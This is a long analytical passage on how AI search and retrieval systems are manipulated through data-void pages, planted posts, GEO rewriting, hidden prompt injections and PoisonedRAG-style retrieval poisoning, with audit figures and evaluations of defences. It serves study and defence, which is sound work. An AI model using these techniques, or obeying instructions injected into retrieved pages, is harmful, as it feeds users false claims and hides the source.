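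Wikipedia's editors also report a flood of brand promotion aimed at AI tools, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. The burden on them is an old problem. In 2011 West, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Autonomous Link Spam Detection in Purely Collaborative Environments*, described Wikipedia's defence against spam as entirely a volunteer effort, and most of it began only after a link had gone live. They built a classifier that caught 64 percent of spam links with a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. To see what this would mean in practice, suppose that spam made up 1.5 percent of the 188,210 new links they considered, which is the share that trusted editors had undone as plainly unproductive. The classifier would flag

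2,865 × 0.64 ≈ 1,834 spam links

185,345 × 0.005 ≈ 927 legitimate links

About a third of the software's flags would be wrong. Software this accurate can help volunteers decide where to look first, but they still have to do much of the checking. The software examined links, so it would not help detect a false sentence without one.

Human checking works best where many people are watching. Zhang and colleagues describe an editor on Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade. They also cite research that found well-organised Reddit communities corrected misinformation more often than others, and that some of those others consistently voted for unreliable material. An AI company that trusts all of Reddit equally ignores this difference.

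AI companies get better sources from the volunteers' work without paying them. Google was paying Reddit $60 million for its content, according to a 2024 report that Zhang and colleagues cite, but the money went to the company. With nofollow, by contrast, Google changed its ranking and software makers changed their programs, while bloggers mostly had to do nothing. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites the Cornell Tech study as evidence that Google's rule against manipulating AI answers is difficult to enforce at the source. Demoting a thread because of one planted comment would punish everyone else who wrote in it. Google's site reputation policy puts some responsibility on hosts, but it would be a blunt response to a single comment.

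AI companies could help with little effort. They know which threads and articles their products cite most, and could tell moderators privately so that moderators can watch those pages first. Even a short list would be useful if a few editable pages supply many answers, as the Cornell Tech results suggest. Publishing the list would also help manipulators, who now have to run searches to find the pages.

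The companies also need to stop citing pages sooner after a host removes them. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 of their articles on the eleventh day of a 15-day test, but Doubao kept citing the invented engineering concept from the deleted pages until the test ended. Several other products also kept citing deleted articles, though less often.

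## False pages on subjects that nobody else has covered

Planted posts influence AI answers most when no other page covers the subject, as with the invented engineering concept that researchers posted on public platforms. In May 2018, Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for a search query that returns few or no results, usually because it is obscure and rarely searched. Most voids do no harm until something makes many people search for the same words.

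### Five kinds of void

In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd describe five kinds of data void that manipulators exploit. The examples below come from summaries of their report by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019) and in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* by Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026).

| Kind | How the void arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for a name before reporters have published reliable information | After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs in November 2017, searches for the town's name brought up false claims blaming left-wing groups |
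| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin a phrase, publish pages about it and then get it into the news | Conspiracy forums called survivors and parents of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting "crisis actors", and the phrase reached national news six years later |
| Outdated terms | Writers drop an expression before searchers do | Activists and institutions wrote less about "social justice", and hostile pages about "social justice warriors" took their place |
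| Fragmented concepts | Two wordings for one subject lead to separate sets of pages | In 2018, "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different sources with different political slants |
| Problematic queries | Reputable writers do not address a disturbing question in the words people use | "Did the Holocaust happen?" brought up pages by Holocaust deniers |

Ranking doesn't help in a void because it only orders the matching pages, so if they are all bad, a bad page comes first. Under the classic relevance formula, a page can rank first by mentioning an invented word just once. If the word appears on only one page in a collection of 40, its inverse document frequency is 40. A 30-word page that mentions it once scores 1/30 × 40, or about 1.3, and every other page scores zero. Link-based trust doesn't help either if none of the matching pages has any trust.

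Guerra and colleagues point out that readers of an AI answer also miss a warning sign, because they see a few confident paragraphs instead of an odd list of blogs and unfamiliar forums. To avoid the problem, an AI product has to judge whether even the best available page is good enough to use.

### The hot-dog contest and the card-game champion

In 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a list of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, citing an imaginary contest in South Dakota. As he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the list as fact within 24 hours.

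Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI product she tested still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim by then, although the BBC article said it was false. Exposing the lie may therefore have made it harder to displace.

Ron Stoner falsely claimed to be the world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a card game that, as far as he knows, has no world championship. He registered 6nimmt.com for about $12 and posted a press release about his supposed victory in Munich. He then added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article, citing the press release. Several chatbots named him as champion when he asked. Stoner wrote both the press release and the paragraph, but they would have looked like two agreeing sources to a model or a casual reader.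 The edit stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until minutes after he published his account. Stoner expects models trained on Wikipedia during that time to have learned the claim, but he did not test this.

### One page in each of 56 voids

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, measured how often such attacks succeed. They drafted 90 fabricated claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, each designed for one of the five kinds of void. They kept 56 that seemed harmless and suited their assigned kind. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. ChatGPT wrote a page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim, and the researchers included invented names and figures that they could recognise in an answer.

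The researchers put 20 of the pages on a website more than six years old that already had links from elsewhere. They put another 21 on new sites at the hosting service GitHub Pages and submitted these to Google by hand. They put the last 15 on new GitHub sites and left search engines to find them.

Twenty-five days later, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers (56 claims × 3 tones × 3 systems). They counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the page, used its details without a link, or listed it as a source without using it. In 144 of the 156 successes, the answer cited the page.

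| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 78.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 14.3% | 42.9% | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All pages | 33.3% | 29.8% | 29.8% | 31.0% |

The overall success rate of 31 percent includes 135 answers about pages that had not been submitted to search engines, which had probably never found them. Without those answers, the rate is 42.3 percent, which is more realistic because an attacker can submit a page in minutes. The submitted and unsubmitted pages were all on new GitHub sites, so the low rate for unsubmitted pages is weak evidence that AI products distrust new sites. An established site helped a great deal on Gemini but not on ChatGPT. The researchers can't tell how much of its advantage came from its age, its links or its hosting,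 because they varied these together.

The products cited pages making false breaking-news claims most often. All three cited a page claiming that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding, whatever the tone of the question. They cited pages on conspiracy questions least often, perhaps because loaded wording triggers their safeguards. The researchers also gave 46 of the pages features that earlier work had linked to AI citations, such as statistics and an opening summary, and left them out of the other ten. They found no significant effect, but with only ten pages for comparison they could have missed a modest one.

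Changing the tone of the question made little difference. The attack succeeded in 33.9 percent of answers to excited questions, 31.0 percent for neutral ones and 28.0 percent for sceptical ones. The best and worst products differed by only 3.6 percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but tone and product may still have an effect, because the sample was large enough to rule out only effects that doubled or halved the odds of success. Halving the odds would lower a 31 percent success rate to about 18 percent, so a tone or product that lowered it to 25 percent could have gone undetected.

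The tone of the question did affect how often answers included a warning. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a false page, 40 (26.8 percent) expressed any doubt about it. These were 18 of the 44 answers to sceptical questions, 14 of the 55 to excited ones and 8 of the 50 to neutral ones. Across the whole experiment, the products passed on the false material without a warning in 109 of 504 answers, or about one in five.

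These rates apply to people who already have the attacker's words in mind. Someone who asks which supplements are safe for a child will not come across a page about one invented supplement unless the question names it. The attacker has to spread the name first, perhaps in a parents' forum. Adding two more phrases from the false page to the neutral questions raised the success rate from 31.0 to 38.7 percent, so coaching people more thoroughly helps the attacker. Each attack used only one page, though, and several pages that seemed to confirm one another might have succeeded more often.

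### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, concluded that the network probably aimed to manipulate AI more than to reach human readers, according to Meduza (2025). This tactic, called "LLM grooming", involves publishing so much text that models absorb it in training or find it when they search.

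The following month, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit titled *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). It reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33 percent of the time. The audit also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

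The audit tested 15 false claims, according to the report text in the AI Incident Database. Gizmodo reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55 percent of answers, debunked it in 48.22 percent and gave no real answer in 18.22 percent. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the audit for withholding its full list of questions and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. They also said it had counted some answers as repeating a claim when those answers had identified the claim as disinformation. Outsiders cannot check how NewsGuard sorted the answers without seeing them.

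For their own test, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in April 2025. They asked each chatbot each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 32 answers per question and 416 in all. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Cited a Pravda site |
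|---|---|---|---|
| Three broad questions | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Five questions from NewsGuard | Whether a Ukrainian defence official stole $46 million | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Five narrow questions based on Pravda stories | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The researchers conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They argue that successful grooming should have produced Pravda citations on broad questions as well as narrow ones. Most of the answers that cited Pravda also treated its claims with caution. Four used a Pravda link to support a false claim, and about a third of the other 30 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". However, nearly all the citations came from Copilot, and many came from repeated answers to the same few questions, so this is fairly weak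 evidence about chatbots in general.

Narrow questions can't account for the gap between NewsGuard's 33 percent and the later 5 percent. Ten of the 13 questions in the later test were also narrow, and even if all 21 supporting answers came from those ten, the rate on those questions would be only 6.6 percent (21 of 320). The two teams tested different sets of chatbots and sorted the answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues also asked for a yes or no with a list of sources, which may have encouraged more careful answers. They ran their test about six weeks after NewsGuard publicised its findings, so new articles may have filled some of the voids and companies may have fixed some of the problems.

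The two explanations are also compatible. Even millions of Pravda pages would lose to established news organisations on a well-covered subject, so a grooming campaign might succeed only in voids. The finding shows where false pages get through, but little about why the network published them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could aim at voids, but think Pravda would then concentrate on niche subjects instead of republishing everything. Ridl also sees no contradiction between the two studies, and NewsGuard's Sadeghi wrote about data voids herself in Lawfare in June 2025.

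Leaked documents provide better evidence of intent, though from a different organisation. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report on 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions. The files describe plans for reference sites resembling Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three such sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* reports a similar campaign from outside Russia, in which a fake American think tank with Israeli funding published more than half a million words in nine days to influence chatbots.

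Neither side of the Pravda dispute has shown that training on the network's text affects models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports early evidence that this text has entered training data, and cites the 250-document experiment. But Pravda's broader claims about the war compete with years of news coverage, unlike that experiment's trigger phrase.

### What later audits add

Audits since then have produced very different figures, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a test by the research organisation ISD, which asked four chatbots questions in five languages about much-discussed subjects such as peace talks and refugees. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian outlet, and Miller, a co-author of that study, gives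 the main result in *AI Manipulation*. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on claims with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Audit | Answers | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | Support for a false claim | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues at Demos, 2026 | 3,000 | Support for the outlet's claim | 16.6% |
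| Maristany de las Casas, 2025 | 300 | A citation of any Russian state-linked source | 18% |
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Not stated | Repetition of a false claim | 33% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Repetition of a contested or false claim, with or without a caveat | About 70% |

GDI's figure is so high partly because it includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it in 60 percent of answers and presented it as true in 28 percent, or about 20 percent of all its answers. Mistral flagged or contradicted the claims it repeated in 20 percent of answers and presented them as true in 48 percent, or about 34 percent of all its answers. Asking a question only once can also be misleading. Mistral was asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and its answers ranged from saying there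 was no evidence to stating it as settled fact.

The ISD audit supports the view that Pravda rarely gets through on well-covered subjects, since only two links in the whole test led to the network. Results also varied with wording. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions and 24 percent of answers to questions that demanded material for a pro-Russian position. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that leading questions may have affected the Demos figure too, and that Demos did not prove that anyone had built the sites to influence AI. Still, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that a further 31 percent of answers in the Demos audit used the outlet's claims without naming the source, and only 52 percent rebutted them.

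### Refusals and warnings

AI products can already report that they found nothing. Before Guerra and colleagues published their pages, they asked ChatGPT about each proposed claim and, for most kinds of void, kept those on which it reported little or no information. The problem began once a single page existed. A product could keep declining to answer until it has better sources. Gemini, which refused some of ISD's loaded questions, cited the fewest Russian state-linked sources of the four chatbots. But a strict rule would also block answers to honest questions about a new restaurant or a village whose only historian has a personal website. None of the audits measured how often this would happen.

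Wrongly warning users about information does less harm than wrongly withholding it, because they can still read it. Google tried warnings in ordinary search, using a banner to tell users that the results might not include reliable information on the topic. Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media and found the banner on 0.021 percent of them in October 2023 (*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, 2025). By September 2024 the banner had disappeared, although the quality of the results had barely changed.

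Google also applied the banner inconsistently. When the researchers repeated the queries every few hours, an average of 3.2 percent of the queries that had shown a banner lost it by the next search. The banner never appeared on searches restricted to a single website, even a notoriously unreliable one. Using a model they had trained to recognise low-quality results, the researchers found 29 to 58 times as many voids as Google had labelled.

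An AI product could warn users more usefully by stating that all its information on a claim comes from one recently created site. Claude did something similar in GDI's test, noting that every report it had found about Volnoye came from Russian state media. The 16 percent warning rate for neutral questions in Guerra and colleagues' experiment suggests that products seldom do this without prompting. Users can improve their chances of getting a warning by asking sceptically, but even then most answers that used a false page carried none.

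### Independent sources and blocklists

Requiring two sources would have stopped all 56 of Guerra and colleagues' attacks, at least until the attacker published a second page. It wouldn't have stopped Stoner, whose two sources agreed because he wrote both. A product would have to check whether sources are independent, much as search engines began to count a domain's many pages as one source. The 150 Pravda sites would then count as a single source. Independence is harder to check when other people repeat the material, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda sites.

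Stoner suggests looking for new Wikipedia passages that cite only one outside source, whose domain was registered at about the same time. Software could easily run this check, and it would have caught his edit. It would miss an attacker who bought an older domain and would flag some honest organisations that had just launched a website. Flagging such passages for an editor therefore seems safer than deleting them automatically.

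AI companies can also block sites they know to be deceptive. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to outlets under EU sanctions, so companies have not made full use even of public lists. But blocking has limits. When GDI tested a longer list that excluded 191 sites, the number of Claude's answers that drew on those sites in search fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), although 34 answers are too few to detect a modest effect. Other sites may have carried the same claims. In the ISD audit, for example, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

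### Filling voids in advance

Golebiewski and boyd recommend that search engines and publishers work together to find risky voids and fill them with good material before manipulators can exploit them. This suits outdated terms and conspiracy questions, because people search for the same words for years and a historian or health agency can answer them directly. But the work needs upkeep. In Robertson and colleagues' data, only about 36 percent of the pages Google returned for a query were still there five months later.

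Breaking news leaves much less time, and nobody can write in advance about a term that a manipulator has yet to invent. A later correction can fill the gap, but it needs careful wording, since Germain's BBC article exposed his hot-dog title and probably also helped him keep it. Complete official lists could help with some unforeseeable inventions. If the publisher of 6 Nimmt! listed all its recognised tournaments, an AI product could treat a championship missing from the list as doubtful. A regulator's full register of approved hearing aids would do the same for an invented model, if the product checked the register before relying on the seller's page.

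## Documents written to sway the model that reads them

When a subject has several good sources, a retrieved page won't necessarily influence the answer. The model reads it alongside rival pages and may use a lot of it or none. Search engines scored pages mainly by words and links, and people read the results. A language model also responds to a page's claims, tone and evidence, and sometimes to instructions in the text, so a manipulator has more ways to influence the answer.

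### Rewriting a page to fill more of the answer

The experiment that gave generative engine optimisation its name measured how much rewriting can achieve. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave GPT-3.5 the text of Google's top five results for each of 1,000 test questions and had it write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and compared the answers. They measured a page's visibility by how much of the answer cited it:

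visibility = Σ words(s) × e^(−position(s)/n) / total words

The sum runs over the sentences s that cite the page, and n is the number of sentences in the answer. Earlier sentences count more because people are more likely to read them. In an answer of four equally long sentences, the first counts about 2.1 times as much as the fourth (e^0.75). The researchers then scaled the scores so that they added up to 100 percent across all the pages in an answer.

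| Change to the page | Average visibility |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Quotations added | 27.2% |
| Statistics added | 25.2% |
| More fluent prose | 24.7% |
| Citations added | 24.6% |
| Simpler language | 22.0% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |

Marketers often claim that GEO raises visibility by 40 percent. The figure comes from adding quotations to pages, which raised visibility by 41 percent in relative terms but only 7.9 percentage points. This was the best result of nine methods on one measure, for pages the model was already reading. On Perplexity, a live product, quotations raised visibility from 24.1 to 29.1 percent. Martinez rejects the 40 percent figure as a general claim. He reports that later studies found that such rules of thumb transfer poorly between systems, and that a page's position among the retrieved pages often matters more.

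Because the shares add up to 100 percent, one page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115 percent on average and the page ranked first lost 30 percent. They welcome this as a chance for small sites that cannot attract many links, but it would equally help a spammer whose page Google had rightly ranked fifth. Most of the seven tactics that researchers later tried on 450 test sites also changed a page's wording or layout.

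### Hidden instructions and the sellers' dilemma

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) tested a cruder method on Bing Copilot and Perplexity. The researchers made 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news sites, and put prompt injections on some of them. A prompt injection is text in a document that a model may follow as if it were the user's instruction. The researchers could hide this text from human visitors.

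Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0 percent of the time without an injection and 59.4 percent of the time with one. It recommended real cameras from brands such as Nikon 57.9 percent of the time in both cases. The researchers had told Bing to look at their site, so the figures describe what happens after retrieval, not how often Bing would find such a page.

An injection can also affect how a model treats other people's pages. In one test, a page told Bing to cite only an invented newspaper, which had a separate page. This worked at most 25 percent of the time, compared with 95 to 100 percent when the promoted page contained the injection itself. But in 80 percent of the successes, the answer didn't mention the page containing the injection, so a user who checked the sources would not have found it. The method worked best when the injection was on the last page the model read, whereas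 search spammers want their pages to rank first.

Nestaas and colleagues then let four products compete and varied how many used injections. They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone cheats than if no one does. A seller had an incentive to join in once rivals had started, yet as injections spread, the products as a group got fewer recommendations than they would have without any injections. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often recommended nothing when its input contained several injections. Link spam differs because some site always ranks first, however many cheat. The dilemma harms users as well as sellers, and no seller can end it by stopping alone.

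Microsoft added protections to Bing after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024. Hidden text also worked poorly in the 2026 test of 13 newer models.

### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

A document can change a model's answer through false statements alone, without instructing the model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system looks up passages and answers from them. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and adds a few texts to the collection that the system searches.

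Each text must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition requires it to be among the passages closest in meaning to the question, usually the top five. The system measures closeness by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means. The generation condition requires the text to make the model give the false answer when the model is given no other passage.

Other attacks in the same experiment show that a text needs both to be retrieved and to sway the model. In a collection of about 2.7 million passages, texts the system retrieved that did not support the false answer succeeded at most 3 percent of the time, and texts that might have swayed the model but were not retrieved succeeded 2 percent of the time. When Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question that met both conditions, the model gave the false answer to 97 percent of the questions.

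That figure comes from nearly ideal conditions for the attacker. The attacker had planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so the model usually read almost nothing else. On another set of questions, where the attack had succeeded 94 to 99 percent of the time, the researchers had the system retrieve 50 passages, about five of them planted. The success rate fell to between 41 and 43 percent, which is still high given that only about a tenth of the passages were planted.

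Zou and colleagues also assume that the attacker can write to the index, the searchable collection of documents. They justify this by citing Carlini and colleagues' work on edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots. This is reasonable for a system that searches a copy of Wikipedia, or a company database that many employees can edit. On the open web, a page first has to be found and ranked, and nearly all the spam in the thousand-page test failed at that stage. The 97 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to AI search products, except perhaps in a data void.

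### More correct passages, fewer successful attacks

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how well poisoning attacks work when more passages contain the correct answer. They ran 13 attacks on five standard sets of questions and passages, and on ten expanded versions to which they had added such passages. The table shows how often three of the attacks succeeded on the standard set Natural Questions and its expanded versions.

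| Attack | Standard | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Injected instructions | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, designed to get the most from each planted text | 88% | 50% | 20% |

PoisonedRAG did worse than in its original test even on the standard set. The system retrieved the planted texts equally well in both tests, so the drop probably came from the switch from Google's older PaLM 2 to GPT-4o mini.

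In the standard set, the system usually found only one passage with the correct answer, which left room in the top five for planted ones. In the expanded sets, correct passages took most of those places, and the F1 score for retrieving PoisonedRAG's texts fell from 0.96 to 0.19. This supports the advice to fill data voids in advance, but the test conditions favoured that defence because the added passages answered the exact questions and were close to them in meaning. Many accurate web pages cover a subject without directly answering a particular question.

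### Filters, prompts and the limits of each

Zhang and colleagues also compared seven defences. These are some of the results for PoisonedRAG on the standard version of Natural Questions, the version that favours the attacker.

| Defence | False answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% |
| Rewording the question before searching | 62% | 25% |
| Removing passages with unusually predictable or unpredictable wording | 60% | 27% |
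| Prompting the model to weigh the passages (InstructRAG) | 57% | 39% |
| Answering from passages separately, then combining (RobustRAG) | 31% | 43% |
| Filtering passages and changing how the model answers (TrustRAG) | 5% | 68% |

Rewording did nothing against PoisonedRAG, although it seemed to keep out much of the spam in the thousand-page test. PoisonedRAG's texts match the question's meaning, which rewording preserves. Filters that check wording also failed, as they had with planted Reddit posts, because the false passages were written in normal prose.

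InstructRAG and similar methods work much better against attacks that try to make a system refuse to answer. InstructRAG reduced the success of one such attack from 87 percent to zero, perhaps because a system can easily disregard a passage that only refuses when other passages answer the question, while a false answer is harder to discount. TrustRAG did best by far, but at least 27 percent of its answers were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the seven defenses gives robust protection.

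Another group of defences addresses the cause of prompt injection, which is that models do not reliably separate instructions from data. Developers can mark which text comes from the user, or train a model to give instructions in retrieved pages a lower priority than the user's. Nestaas and colleagues consider these defences only partly effective, and point out that some of their own manipulations contained no instruction. When several news services competed to be chosen by a model, wildly exaggerated claims were enough to influence its choice. A model that ignores every command on a page still has to use the page's claims, because that is why it retrieves the page.

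### Giving each page one vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a method that limits how much any one page can affect the final answer without trying to identify bad pages. The model answers the question several times, each time from a different page or small group of pages, and software combines the answers. A planted page can spoil only the answer that draws on it.

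The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote. Suppose someone asks whether a certain hearing aid requires a prescription, and the correct answer is no. The product retrieves ten pages. Eight support "no", one outdated page supports "yes", and one doesn't address the question. Each planted page adds a "yes" vote and pushes one of the eight good pages out of the top ten.

| Planted pages | Votes for "no" | Votes for "yes" | Outcome |
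|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | Correct |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | Correct |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | Correct |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | Correct |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | False |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | False |

The correct answer is safe as long as its lead among the remaining genuine pages is larger than the number of planted pages. With three planted pages, the genuine ones favour "no" by five to one, a lead of four, so "no" wins. With four planted pages, the lead is only three, so the correct answer is no longer safe. Each page has one vote however persuasive it is, so the wording of the planted pages doesn't change this limit.

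Reading pages in groups reduces the number of planted pages needed to change the answer. If the model read these ten pages in pairs, there would be five votes, and three planted pages in different pairs could win three of them, a majority. Each vote would draw on more information, though. A system that reads all ten pages together has in effect a single vote, and one planted page may be enough to decide it.

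Most answers are longer than a yes or no. For these, Xiang and colleagues use software to extract the keywords from each separate answer and count how many answers contain each keyword. The model then writes the final answer from the common keywords alone, without seeing the pages again. A planted page can add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word, and the same limit would have defeated keyword stuffing.

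RobustRAG's main advantage is that its protection can be proved, even against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. On a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71 percent correctly without an attack. For 38 percent of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, in tests that mostly assumed one planted passage among ten. The ordinary system answered 69 percent correctly without an attack, but none of its answers had this guarantee. RobustRAG also reduced the success rate of known attacks from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

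The protection disappears when planted pages outnumber useful ones. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that even a person could not find the right answer from such pages alone. They think this is unlikely in web search because an attacker would have to capture most of the top results, but doing so may be cheap in a data void. The 13 posts in the $14 GEO campaign would outvote the genuine pages in a ten-page search if the product retrieved enough of them. Counting one vote per site would reduce the 13 posts to five votes, because they were on five platforms, but it would also merge the views of unrelated people who post on the same platform. The high share of planted passages may also explain why RobustRAG still gave the false answer 31 percent of the time in the 2025 benchmark.

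Voting works less well for recommendations than for facts. Nestaas and colleagues observe that a majority of sources can settle who is president but not which of several competing products to choose. If nine hearing aid makers each have one page recommending their own model, a tenth maker can win the vote by planting two pages for its model.

### Two defence studies from September 2026

In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested defences against well-written pages that make a false claim. They started from the 1,000 test questions in the original GEO study, each with five pages, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite one page per question in two ways. One version kept the facts and improved the presentation, while the other looked just as polished but supported a false claim with invented evidence. Software discarded pairs that did not read naturally, and after people checked the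 rest, 247 questions remained.

The system split the pages into short pieces, and three open models then answered from those pieces. An answer that stated the false claim outright counted as a full success for the attacker, and a hedged answer counted as half a success.

| Defence | Attack success | Blocked, original pages | Blocked, honest rewrite | Blocked, false rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
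| None | 55.7% | – | – | – |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.43% | 0.29% | 0.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.65% | 0.47% | 0.83% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 2.30% | 2.16% | 10.27% |

The last three columns give the share of pieces that each filter removed. Granite Guardian and Llama Guard are general safety filters that screen for material such as threats or dangerous advice, so a polite false claim passes. C-GEO Guard is a small detector that Zheng and colleagues trained to tell false rewrites from honest ones. It nearly halved the attack's success while removing about a tenth of the pieces. Removing so few could have this effect because the system retrieved about 11 pieces per question, and most probably came from the four unaltered pages.

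A false positive rate of 2.3 percent per piece adds up. With 12 pieces per question, the chance that the detector removes at least one harmless piece is

1 − 0.977¹² ≈ 0.24

or about one question in four, if its mistakes are independent. Average accuracy on harmless pages hardly changed, presumably because other pieces contained the same information. False positives can do more damage during an attack. With one model, Granite Guardian made the result worse for 74 questions and better for 57. Zheng and colleagues explain that it sometimes removed honest text that contradicted the false claim.

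A fourth defence had the model check its own answer against the retrieved pages. With this check, one of the three models refused 98.4 percent of questions even when no page had been altered. The check made little difference to the other two. Checking an answer against the same pages cannot expose a false claim that one of those pages supports.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* tests pages that are even harder to detect, because the rewriting leaves the facts unchanged. Each of its 616 test cases has ten pages, including one rewritten by one of seven GEO methods. The system selects five pages for the model to read, and the attack succeeds if the answer uses the rewritten page as a source. The defence, GEO Defender, first reorders the pages with a ranking model trained to put originals above rewritten copies. It then gives the answering model written guidelines on how to use sources,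 developed from earlier successes and failures.

Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, GEO Defender reduced attack success from 50.3 to 6.2 percent. The answers still used 94 percent as much evidence from the other pages as answers written without an attack. A simple warning about manipulated sources reduced success only to 47.0 percent. The warning worked somewhat better for GPT-5.5, but it also made the model use less evidence of every kind. Its use of evidence from the other pages fell from 90 to 72 percent of the level without an attack.

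Neither study shows how well its defence would work against someone trying to evade it. C-GEO Guard reduced the attacks' success rate from 55.7 to 22.1 percent when GPT-5.5 wrote the false pages instead of Claude, but only from 50.6 to 34.4 percent when the rewriting followed newly written instructions. Zheng and colleagues say they did not test attackers who know about the detector, and suggest that editing by hand might weaken it. GEO Defender worked on four rewriting methods that were not used to build it, but these were existing methods for gaining visibility, not attempts to evade a defence. Search spammers changed their pages whenever a filter hurt them, so the reductions in both studies are best read as results for a newly introduced defence, before attackers adapt to it.

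### Where clear writing ends

The two studies disagree about what an attack is. Zheng and colleagues treat a rewrite that keeps the facts as legitimate, and count blocking it as a false positive. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* treats such a rewrite as the attack, and follows Martinez in holding that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than method. A ranking model cannot detect intent, so if a hospital hired an editor to add sources and figures to its hearing-aid guide, GEO Defender might demote the guide along with a manipulator's page.

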